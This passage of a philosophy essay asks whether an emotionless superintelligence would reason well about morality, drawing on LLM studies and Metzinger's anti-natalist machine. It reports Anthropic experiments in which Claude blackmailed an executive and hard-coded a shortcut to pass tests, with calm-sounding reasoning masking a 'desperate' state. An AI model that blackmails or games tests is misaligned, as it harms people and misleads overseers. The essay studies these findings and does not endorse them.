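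Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the early version's rate of blackmail, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Weakening "nervous" also made blackmail more common, seemingly because the model hesitated less.

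Emotion-like states therefore both caused bad conduct and restrained it. Removing all of them to make the model safer would remove the desperation that led to blackmail, but also the nervousness that held the model back. Anthropic's researchers changed one emotion at a time, so we cannot tell whether a model with none would have behaved better or worse.

It is also unclear what the nervousness was about. The model may have represented a worry about hurting the executive, or only a worry that the plan would fail. Fear of the police can make a thief steal less without making him more honest. To tell the two worries apart, the researchers would have to vary the harm to the executive and the risk of failure separately, much as Gawronski and Ng vary the benefits in their moral dilemmas.

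In another test, which involved no victim, the researchers asked the model for a program that would add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its honest solution was too slow. It then noticed that the test lists all shared a mathematical property, which allowed a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and faded once the shortcut had passed. Steering showed that the pattern was a cause of the cheating, since the model cheated more when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and less when they strengthened "calm".

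When the researchers weakened "calm", the model's reasoning filled with outbursts in capital letters. But when they strengthened "desperate", the model sometimes cheated just as much while its reasoning read as composed and methodical. A hospital system could therefore write a cool, orderly argument for taking the young man's organs while a state like desperation was pushing it towards that conclusion. Anyone who judged the argument by its tone would think the system was dispassionate.

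### Functional emotions without proof of feeling

Anthropic says that none of this shows whether language models feel anything. It claims only that they have functional emotions, which differ from ours. A person's fear usually lasts until the danger has passed, whereas Claude's patterns mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text it is reading or about to write. While Claude writes a story about a widow, they represent her grief, and afterwards they may return to representing Claude's own reactions.

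One could object that the model only represents emotions, as a novelist does, without having any. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" pattern first became active in response to someone else's desperation, when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. But it became active again as the model reasoned about its own situation and decided what to send. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor who gets inside a character's head, the character here being the assistant. A real blackmail email would affect the executive in much the same way whether the desperation belonged to the actor or the character.

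A Vulcan largely lacks functional emotions, so these findings make Claude a poor example of one. If Claude feels nothing, it is closer to a philosophical zombie, though it resembles a human much less than a zombie would. Its moral successes and failures are therefore weak evidence about how a reasoner without any emotion would judge. They are more relevant to Véliz's view that a being must actually feel something. When a user asked Claude to help keep young, low-income users with "high-spending behavior" engaged, the "angry" pattern was active throughout its reasoning, and Claude recognised that the request was harmful, which the for-profit college's algorithm could not do. Claude did not treat the request as a mere instruction, though Véliz could still say that it did not understand what being exploited is like.

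Other language models have similar patterns. Jeong steered nine small models, the smallest being a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 pairs of texts. In one case, doubling the strength of the steering towards "calm" cut the classifier's estimated probability that GPT-2's text was angry from 94.5% to 4.1%. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes a related study whose input texts contained no emotion words, so any differences in activity had to come from the model's own mechanisms.

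These patterns also appear in GPT-2, which can hardly follow a moral argument, so they can be present without having much significance. Making a paragraph sound calmer is a much smaller effect than changing whether a system commits blackmail, and the evidence that emotion-like states influence decisions comes mainly from Claude.

### How models compare with ordinary people

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (PNAS, 2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to the abstract on the website Ethical Psychology (2025), the models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a calculation of costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and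 did so more often than people. A second study, with 474 participants, confirmed this preference for inaction.

The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose a woman asks whether she should move her father into a care home, and later whether she should keep him at home. If those are her only options, answering "no" to both gives her no advice. Cheung's team tested for this with dilemmas from Reddit, asking about an action and then about its opposite. 404 Media reports an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" for people, and gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. According to PsyPost, the models again preferred inaction in these everyday dilemmas, but people did not.

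Such results are hard to interpret. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a model's "no" to a yes-or-no question may reflect disapproval of the action, but it may also reflect a bias towards the word "no" or towards whichever option comes second. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, though the labels are morally irrelevant. These are faults in reasoning, and there is no obvious reason to think that a capacity for pain would correct them.

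If models were emotionally detached, an irrelevant mood should not affect their verdicts. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by putting a short story before each moral question. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The questions included easy ones, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On average, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral option.

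Most of that drop had little to do with emotion, though. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones in any of the four models, so Llama must have done much worse after a story of any kind. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, showed the clearest sign of an emotional effect when it judged other people's everyday behaviour. It was 48 points more likely to call the behaviour wrong after an unpleasant story than after no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one. A person in a bad mood may also judge others harshly. But three of the four models had at most four billion parameters, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at ignoring an irrelevant story.

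### How models compare with ethicists

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues tested whether a model could compete with a professional at giving moral advice. They used The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that people rated GPT-4o's advice above that of a representative sample of humans on qualities such as trustworthiness and correctness, and also above Appiah's. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns may have been in the model's training data.

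Their own study used twenty columns published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They showed it one example of Appiah's writing to reduce differences in style. The 187 participants were members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy who work on ethics. None of them knew which advice came from the model. Participants found the two sources about equally useful when rating single pieces of advice, but chose the model's advice 57% of the time when they had to pick between the two. The ethics experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were only 17 of them, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

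Advice can be useful without being right, and good writing can make it seem better than it is. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of an earlier study in which people compared ChatGPT-4's moral reasoning with that of undergraduates. The example of Appiah's prose reduces this problem in the newer study but may not remove it. People can also be prejudiced against the machine. In a further experiment with 642 people, 72.6% of those who had seen only the dilemma preferred advice from a human expert. Among people who read both answers without knowing who wrote them, 46.3% preferred Appiah's.

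MoReBench is a stricter test, which checks moral analyses against philosophers' lists of the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Strong models' answers covered only about 60% to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison was unfair because the models wrote essays while the philosophers wrote checklists. When Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were asked to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, they covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points.

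The result shows that models can list most of the considerations philosophers think matter. However, Llama 3.2 3B covered 81.2%, even though it is far less capable than the other three. Perhaps moral considerations are easy to learn from text, or perhaps a long list of sensible points will match most of another list, especially when a language model judges the matches. Either way, the result doesn't show whether a model gives each consideration the right weight. In the transplant case, everyone can list the five lives and the young man's refusal, but people disagree about which matters more. Zhu and Lazar think their results also show some ability to weigh considerations, but they accept that a model can write good checklists and still fail in messier situations.

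### What agreement with people shows

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts and reasons on 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators 88.3% to 88.9% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other about as often, although agreeing with a majority is usually easier than agreeing with one person.

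The reasons matched less well. In one question, someone asks whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver says no, because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators said the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while every model classified the excuse as morally wrong. Across all the questions about excuses, the annotators' most common reason for a verdict was that the excuse was irrelevant, whereas the models most often picked "morally wrong". The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did. Such a model might output that Ruth should deliver the letters because throwing them away would be disrespectful, and leave out that she gave her word. Hills would count identifying the right reason as part of moral understanding.

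Still, people often give different reasons too. Machidon and colleagues compared which principles human annotators and models chose from a list of ten. They measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. If one judge picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. For everyday wrongdoing, the average was 0.42 between two annotators, 0.35 between an annotator and a model, and 0.69 between two of the three leading models. The models differed from people only slightly more than people differed from one another, but they were much more similar to each other than people were. All the annotators had a broadly Central European background, so a wider range of people might have agreed less.

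A model's agreement with people is weak evidence that its verdicts are true, because the model learned from people. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi note in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) that language models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training text. Those patterns include our mistakes. For example, Chu, Liu and colleagues found in *Road Rage Against the Machine* (2026) that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars.

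Agreement does show that a system can reach most ordinary human verdicts without any known experience of pain. This counts against the claim that such a system would make obvious moral mistakes because it had never suffered. But the system relied heavily on help from people who have suffered, and the studies mostly test situations that people have written about many times.

### What people expect

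*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about subjective experience in AI, meaning any experience at all, including perception. The researchers' median estimate was a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience already existed, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's median estimates were 5%, 30% and 60%. These estimates are opinions, since neither group has a reliable test for experience.

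Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a judge or a therapist, but most AI researchers did not. Both groups were divided on whether systems with experience would behave more morally towards humanity, and 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers thought they would be more dangerous than systems without it. Many people therefore seem to fear a machine with feelings more than one without them, contrary to the hope that vulnerability and empathy would make machines safer.

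AI companies disagree about whether present models might suffer. Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally), but thinks the possibility is serious enough to justify caution. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, writes in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems "do not feel, experience, or suffer".

### Training with less human text

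Anthropic found that Claude acquired its emotion patterns in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text written mostly by people. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model that represents anger can predict the message better. Later training made some patterns, such as "gloomy" and "reflective", more readily active and others, such as "enthusiastic", less so. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to rely mainly on search rather than imitation, which would make it less likely to acquire human emotions in this way.

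A system trained without human text might still develop something similar. In the programming test, the "desperate" state grew stronger with each failure and made the model more willing to try a shortcut. A state with that effect could help any system rewarded for solving hard problems in a limited time, so it might arise without human text. Hesitation about hurting people would be less likely to arise unless the rewards depended on how people fared. Such a system could therefore develop something like the desperation that led to blackmail without the nervousness that restrained it. This is speculation, because the models in these experiments had all learned from human writing.

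Anthropic suggests that developers could watch for spikes in patterns such as "desperate" as an early warning of bad behaviour. That would be harder in a system with few human concepts, because the researchers found Claude's patterns by asking it for stories about human emotions. The same method might miss internal states that are unfamiliar to humans.

The studies of moral judgement would apply even less to a system trained on little human writing. Present models can rate a burn as worse than a bruise because people have described both, and such a system would lack those descriptions as well as the experience. It could read them later, but it would need some reason to let them affect its decisions. However, if it reached the same moral conclusions as people before reading their writing, its agreement would be much better evidence than Claude's, because it could not have copied the answers.

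## Who is mistaken when people reject the machine's conclusion

A system that reasons much better than people may one day reach a moral conclusion that almost everyone rejects, and people would then have to decide whether to believe the system or their own judgment. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an extreme case in which a superintelligence that wants what is best for humanity concludes that humanity would be better off not existing.

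### A benevolent argument for extinction

In Metzinger's scenario, the machine can draw on all of human science and the internet, and people accept that it is better than they are at moral reasoning. It respects the values they gave it and has been advising them on politics. Its argument is roughly as follows.

1. People and other sentient animals suffer, or fail to get what they want, far more often than they realise. Almost none of them has a life in which the good makes up for the bad.
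2. People cannot see this because evolution gave them an existence bias, which makes them do almost anything to go on existing. The machine does not have this bias.
3. By people's own values, preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. Therefore it would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth never to exist.

Metzinger notes that anti-natalists generally do not want to kill anyone, so the machine would presumably ask people to stop having children. He expects people would respond by declaring war on it. He doesn't predict that this will happen, and he allows that the claim about how much people suffer may be false. He asks how we would argue with such a machine if it gently explained its findings to us.

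Metzinger leaves open how much more suffering should count than happiness. Suppose a child's life would contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. If suffering counts double, the life is worth 100 − 80 = 20, and the machine should welcome it. If suffering counts triple, the life is worth 100 − 120 = −20. If no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering, the machine should prevent every life that would include even one toothache. In that case, it would not need to show that people suffer more than they realise.

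### Where other views would object

Metzinger does not say whether his machine can feel. If it cannot, its lack of experience would matter most when it judges that nearly every life contains more bad than good. A hospital system can learn how bad two pains are by asking patients who have had both. But most people say they are glad to be alive, and this machine concludes that they are deceiving themselves. It therefore rejects the testimony it would otherwise depend on, and it would have no experience of its own to use instead.

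Some evidence also counts against the machine's claim. In a 2015 study, Debra Trampe and colleagues used a phone app to ask more than 11,000 people what they were feeling at various moments. People reported positive emotions about two and a half times as often as negative ones. Metzinger could answer that an hour of agony outweighs many pleasant hours, or that people deceive themselves in these reports too. But if no report could count against the claim, the machine has to support it without relying on reports.

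A follower of Hume would ask why the love of life is a bias. Metzinger does not believe in moral facts, so the machine cannot be comparing our attachment to life with the truth about life's value. It is trying to make our values consistent with one another. Since the love of life is one of those values, someone has to decide that the others should override it.

Jonas would say that the machine is mistaken, because a creature that did not try to go on living would have no values to distort. Metzinger says that a fully rational superintelligence would never have a problem with ending its own existence. He regards this as freedom from bias, whereas Jonas's followers would regard it as a reason not to let the machine judge. Scheffler's asteroid example suggests a further loss. If people's projects matter to them partly because others will come after them, the last generation would lose a great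 deal even if nobody physically harmed it.

Rationalists need not accept the conclusion either. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reason from an impartial standpoint, as the machine does, but Gloor points out in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* that they suggest happiness and suffering may be strongly symmetrical. Two machines with no love of life could disagree about whether they are. Byrnes's worry that a superintelligence would not care about people does not apply here, because Metzinger stipulates that it does care.

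Metzinger also suggests an alternative that requires no change in the machine's values. A machine clever enough to discover that most lives go badly may also be able to make them go well, perhaps by changing how our brains work. He objects that wild animals would still suffer. But they would suffer without humans too, and no people would be left to help them.

### The ruler with the painless weapon

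The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all, instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) replied by imagining a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering, and on Popper's principle the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought this would plainly be wicked and concluded that the principle is wrong. The philosopher Simon Knutsson notes that Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument in Swedish three years earlier, against his own theory.

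Smart saw that Popper could also appeal to the principles of tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, since a ruler who kills everyone is presumably a tyrant. Smart answered that we resist tyranny mainly because even kind tyrants cause misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer after the weapon went off. He thought that if we really believed reducing suffering came first, it would override the other two principles and we would call the ruler the saviour of mankind.

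Smart agrees with Metzinger's machine that minimising suffering leads to extinction. Smart concludes from this that we should not minimise suffering, while the machine concludes that we should accept extinction. Both inferences are valid, as are those on the two sides of the transplant argument.

The machine's plan is gentler than the ruler's because nobody is murdered. But if only suffering matters, the ruler's plan is better, because the weapon would spare the last people on Earth from growing old with no one younger to nurse them, as they would under the machine's plan. A machine that refuses to use the weapon must therefore believe that something besides suffering matters, such as people's right not to be killed. People can then ask whether what it values might also count in favour of having children.

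### Whether revulsion is evidence

Smart relies on our horror at what the ruler would do, but the machine would attribute that horror to existence bias. People's rejection of a conclusion is evidence against it only if they would be less likely to reject it if it were true.

Suppose we think a moral conclusion is as likely to be true as false. If people reject 90% of false conclusions and only 30% of true ones, their rejecting this one should make us 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% confident that it is false. Now suppose people would certainly reject extinction if it were wrong, but their wish to stay alive makes them 99% likely to reject it even if it were right. Their rejection should then raise our confidence that it is wrong only from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%. If the bias is that strong, human revulsion is almost no evidence about whether extinction is wrong. But the bias gives us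 no reason to favour extinction either, and it doesn't discredit our reactions to most other questions. For example, the wish to stay alive hardly explains why people think Ruth should deliver the letters.

The bias may also be weaker than Metzinger thinks. Parents and soldiers sometimes give up their lives for others. A wish to prolong one's own life would not explain why people reject the machine's advice, because they could follow it and still live to old age. The explanation requires a second bias, in favour of having descendants, but many people happily choose to have no children.

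### Fitting principles to cases

When principles conflict with reactions to cases, philosophers usually look for what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They start with judgements about particular cases and principles that seem to explain them, then revise both until they fit together. They may give up a principle that conflicts with a firm judgement, or a judgement that conflicts with a well-supported principle. Thomson works this way when she tests one rule after another against her trolley cases.

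Someone who thinks about Smart's ruler may begin with three beliefs: that we should always minimise suffering, that the weapon would do so, and that using it would be wicked. She cannot keep all three, but she could make her beliefs consistent by deciding that happiness matters too, that suffering matters more than happiness only when we are choosing how to treat people who already exist, or that the ruler should use the weapon after all.

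Metzinger's machine faces the same choice on behalf of everyone. It argues that we care more about suffering than happiness, citing the common intuition that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier. But that intuition is about people who already exist. Someone can rush to help a child with a broken arm and still think it was good that the child was born.

Gloor doubts there is a single correct way to teach a machine what humans mean by ethics. If its designers tell it to infer people's values from their choices, it can never find that people are biased in favour of existing, because whatever they choose counts as what they value. If the designers tell it to work out what people would want if they were better informed and less hypocritical, it must pick one of many ways to settle the conflicts in each person's mind. A machine that recommended extinction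 might therefore have discovered very little about human values. Its recommendation might have followed from a decision its designers made years earlier, perhaps without noticing.

### Values that evolution chose

The search for reflective equilibrium has to start from some values, and evolution had a large influence on which values people start with. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses this influence to argue against moral realism. She lists some judgements that people make in nearly every culture, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return favours. The first on her list is that we have reason to do whatever helps us survive. A creature that thought the opposite would have died without leaving descendants. She suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might feel called on to kill other men's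 children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

Street then asks how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral facts that realists believe in. One answer is that they are unrelated. In that case, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may say that we can correct our values by reflecting. Street replies that when we reflect, we test some of our values against others, and evolution influenced those too, so our reflection is subject to the same distortion.

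The other answer is that evolution favoured people who could see moral truths, just as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street thinks this is bad science. We can explain why people look after their children by the fact that children whose parents did so were more likely to survive. Saying that the parents had also noticed a moral fact adds nothing. She concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who have them, and that a value judgement is true for us if it would survive in our reflective equilibrium.

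This explains where existence bias might come from, but it also undermines the machine's case. We evolved to hate pain for much the same reason that we evolved to love life. Street asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, which would be unlikely to survive. If an evolutionary origin discredits the love of life, it also discredits the hatred of suffering, on which the machine's argument depends.

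Street's example of a patient with a broken leg challenges the view that pain is different because anyone who feels it can tell that it is bad. The patient takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. If the sensation is still pain, it seems odd to insist that it gives him a reason to stop it. If it is no longer pain because he does not mind it, then pain is bad partly because we mind it, and minding is an attitude. Kahane would resist the first of these two claims, since he thinks pain may be bad because of how it feels.

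Street does not discuss machines, but she says one could make a similar argument about any strong influence on our values. A language model learns which acts to call wrong from writing by people whom evolution shaped, and its developers then reward the answers they like. Nobody compares the answers with an independent moral truth at any stage, because nobody has a list of such truths. If Street is right about humans, a realist has as little reason to trust the machine's values as our own. A machine that lost our existence bias could still keep every other distortion it had learned from us.

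Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that a realist can answer Street whether a normative claim, such as that pain is bad, is true or false. If it is true, evolution happened to push us towards the truth when it made us avoid pain. If it is false, we are badly wrong about value, and a realist should admit it. This may save realism, but it does not help people arguing with Metzinger's machine, because they would still have to find out whether the claim is true.

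If Street is right, people who reject extinction after careful reflection are not mistaken, so long as their other values support that rejection. The machine could still show them that they had overlooked something that matters by their own standards, but not that they were wrong by a standard independent of anyone's values.

### Taking the human side

Bernard Williams reached a similar position through a different argument in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". Most people think it matters whether someone is human. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* mention his example of a human trapped in a burning building. We want to help as soon as we hear that someone is inside, without first asking how intelligent the person is. Peter Singer and others call this preference for humans speciesism and compare it to racism.

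Williams thinks these critics misunderstand what people are claiming. People need only claim that humans matter more to us, who are human. They don't have to believe that humans matter more to the universe, because nothing matters to the universe. In his summary in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he accuses the critics of trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

Williams then imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted visitors from space who conclude that it would be better to remove us. Someone who could find no fault in their reasoning might feel obliged to help them. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is which side you are on. He also considers an ideal observer who takes on all the suffering in the world at once. He says anyone guided by that observer would destroy the planet, and he takes this as a reason not to be guided by it.

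An obvious objection to Williams is that racists and nationalists also ask which side you are on. A white man in 1900 could have said that white people mattered more to him, even if they didn't matter more to the universe. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against this comparison, which both Singer and Julian Savulescu make, and against Savulescu's complaint that species membership is arbitrary. Williams argued that racists rarely treat "he is white" as a reason by itself. They usually support it with false claims about intelligence or character, whereas someone who pulls a human being out of a fire needs no false theory to explain why.

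That difference is real, but it does not cover every case. People who are loyal to their nation can treat foreigners unjustly without believing anything false about them. Loyalty to humans likewise seems a poor reason to torture a harmless visitor from space, but it is a much better reason to refuse to help with our own destruction. The young man in the transplant case may refuse to give up his organs even if he cannot refute the surgeon's arithmetic, and nobody would call him prejudiced in his own favour.

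Williams's question also has less force against Metzinger's machine than against the visitors, because the machine would answer that it was on our side. People who rejected its advice would have to show that it was wrong about what is good for them, which requires arguments like those about Street and reflective equilibrium.

### Happier replacements

Smart thought ordinary utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, could explain why the ruler should not use his weapon. The weapon would destroy all the happiness people were going to enjoy. But this explanation fails if something else could take our place and be happier than us. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks bases a warning on this in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

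Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same amount of electricity, we should, under this theory, give the electricity to them, even if humans died out as a result. He says that many people who shape AI systems lean towards this theory, and he calls its influence on AI companies an insider threat. He fears that they would accept some risk of human extinction for the sake of an enormous amount of happiness, though he does not accuse them of wanting extinction.

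Hendrycks discusses a compromise from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, under which the happiest digital minds would get 99.99% of all resources and humans would keep 0.01%. A total utilitarian would give up very little by accepting it. If each unit of resources produced a thousand times as much well-being in the machines as in people, total well-being would be just under 0.01% lower than if the machines got everything. Hendrycks replies that nobody could control the future so precisely, and that a utilitarian who had to choose between humans and the machines would choose the machines.

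His evidence about what people in the industry believe is thin. He relies partly on a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally better than humans. The argument also applies only to machines that can feel. If superintelligent machines felt nothing, replacing people with them would end human well-being without creating any in the machines, and a total utilitarian would have strong reason to prevent it.

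Like Smart, Hendrycks rejects a theory because most people find its conclusion appalling. A utilitarian could reply that slave owners were also appalled when people told them to weigh everyone's interests equally. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This is a more exact version of Williams's loyalty to humans, and it faces the same reply, since most people are also more closely connected to their own nation than to others.

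Hendrycks also argues that, because AI will affect everyone, it would be undemocratic for a small group to build it around a view that the public rejects. That objection would be fair even if the view were correct.

### Decisions that are not the machine's to make

A surgeon may know that a patient will die without an operation, but if the patient understands this and refuses, being right does not give her the authority to operate. Metzinger's machine could be in the same position toward all of humanity.

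Semler discusses this kind of authority in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*. She imagines a machine that is a fully competent moral agent but is not conscious, and asks whether we should ever prefer that a human make a decision the machine could make equally well. When two human doctors are equally good, it does not matter which of them decides, so one might think that treating the machine differently would be mere speciesism.

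Semler compares a mechanic with a military commander. The mechanic has to decide whether to move Mel up the repair queue because her cat is ill. The commander has to decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on an operation that may kill her. Semler thinks a machine could do the mechanic's job, because Mel only needs someone to consider her request fairly and repair her car, but she does not think a machine should be Eleanor's commander.

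One reason is that soldiers need to feel solidarity with their commander, and the machine could not return the feeling. Semler also assumes that a being without consciousness has no interests or rights of its own. Eleanor therefore could not wrong the machine, although it could wrong her, so they could never be equals.

Her other reason concerns responsibility. If the commander recklessly sent Eleanor to her death, we would want the commander to feel remorse. Semler compares the machine to a company that has spilled oil. The company can pay compensation, accept the blame and change its safety procedures, but it cannot feel remorse. That is enough for some purposes, but people sometimes reasonably want more.

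Semler would keep machines off juries for similar reasons, and adds that a juror should be someone who could one day be in the defendant's place. One could object that an innocent defendant facing twenty years in prison may care more about accuracy than about being judged by equals. Semler assumes that the human and the machine are equally competent, so her argument does not show how many wrongful convictions we should accept to keep juries human.

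If a juror should be able to change places with one defendant, the point seems stronger when the decision is about everyone. Metzinger's machine would not mind ceasing to exist, so it could propose extinction without giving up anything it cared about. It would also be deciding for people who had told it not to. Still, authority is not always necessary. A stranger may pull a child out of the road without asking, and few people would object if a machine with no authority locked the door of a torture chamber while the torturer was out. In those cases, waiting would allow serious harm that almost everyone recognises as harm. Extinction is the opposite case, because the people the machine is trying to protect deny that it is protecting them.

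### Taking a machine's word for it

People could also adopt the machine's conclusion just because they trust the machine. Philosophers call this relying on moral testimony, and it seems odder than relying on testimony about the weather or one's date of birth.

Pessimists about moral testimony explain this in two ways, which Robert Hopkins distinguished in *What Is Wrong with Moral Testimony?* (2007). Some think we cannot get moral knowledge from another person's word. Others think that we can, but that we should not rely on testimony because we ought to grasp the reasons for ourselves. Hills takes the second view. Sliwa, an optimist, points out in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people often ask a friend what they ought to do, and that this can be sensible, for example when they suspect their own interests are clouding their judgement.

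Metzinger's scenario seems to support the optimist. If people are biased about their own existence, they are like someone who asks a friend because she does not trust her own judgment. But they also need to know that the machine is reliable on this question. Suppose it has correctly answered 99% of the moral questions that people could check, and that before hearing its view, they think there is a one in 10,000 chance that humanity ought to die out. If the machine is as reliable about extinction as it was about the other questions, its verdict should raise that chance to about one in a hundred. They should take its conclusion much more seriously than before, but still think it is probably mistaken.

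Metzinger could say that the one in 10,000 figure itself comes from existence bias. If people started at one in ten instead, the same verdict should leave them about 92% confident that the machine was right. So people who agree about the machine's record may still disagree about whether to believe it. Its record may also be a poor guide here, since people could check only the easier cases.

Pessimists have a further reason to hesitate. A couple who gave up having children only because a machine told them to could not explain the decision to themselves or to anyone else. If they later doubted the machine, they would have no other justification for it.

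### Telling a discovery from an error

When AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, experts could check the proof. People can't check a moral conclusion that way, but they can examine the reasons for it one at a time. The claim that lives contain more bad than good is partly factual, and researchers could test it without knowing what conclusion it was meant to support. For the claim that suffering matters more than happiness, people could consider what it implies in ordinary cases, such as how much pain is worth enduring to finish a marathon, before they think about extinction.

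The machine's explanation of why people are wrong should also predict something new. If existence bias distorts our view of our lives, then people should remember their weeks as better than they rated them at the time, and those with the strongest fear of death should misremember the most. If neither prediction held, the machine would have less reason to dismiss what people say about their lives.

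Gloor suggests that we might accept a shocking conclusion if the machine could persuade us "without trickery, only through intellectual arguments". But a superintelligence might be able to persuade people of anything. One could test this by having it argue for its conclusion with one group and against it with another. If both groups ended up equally convinced, their agreement would show only how persuasive the machine was. Agreement would be better evidence for the conclusion if people were convinced mainly when the machine argued for its real view, could answer objections without its help, and still agreed a year later.

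There may be truths that people could never accept, and Metzinger thinks the machine's conclusion would be one of them. Gloor asks whether we should rule out such conclusions in advance by forbidding machines to call the wish to go on existing a bias. That would be safe, but slave owners could have used a similar rule to protect slavery. It would be better to let the machine reach any conclusion and tell people about it, but give it no power to act on the ones they reject. This would prolong suffering until people are convinced if the machine is right, but it would leave them alive to discover the mistake if the machine is wrong.

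People who rejected the abolition of slavery could test the case for it by asking those who had been enslaved whether they were better off free. Nobody could ever confirm the machine's conclusion that way, because the beings it was meant to benefit would never exist.
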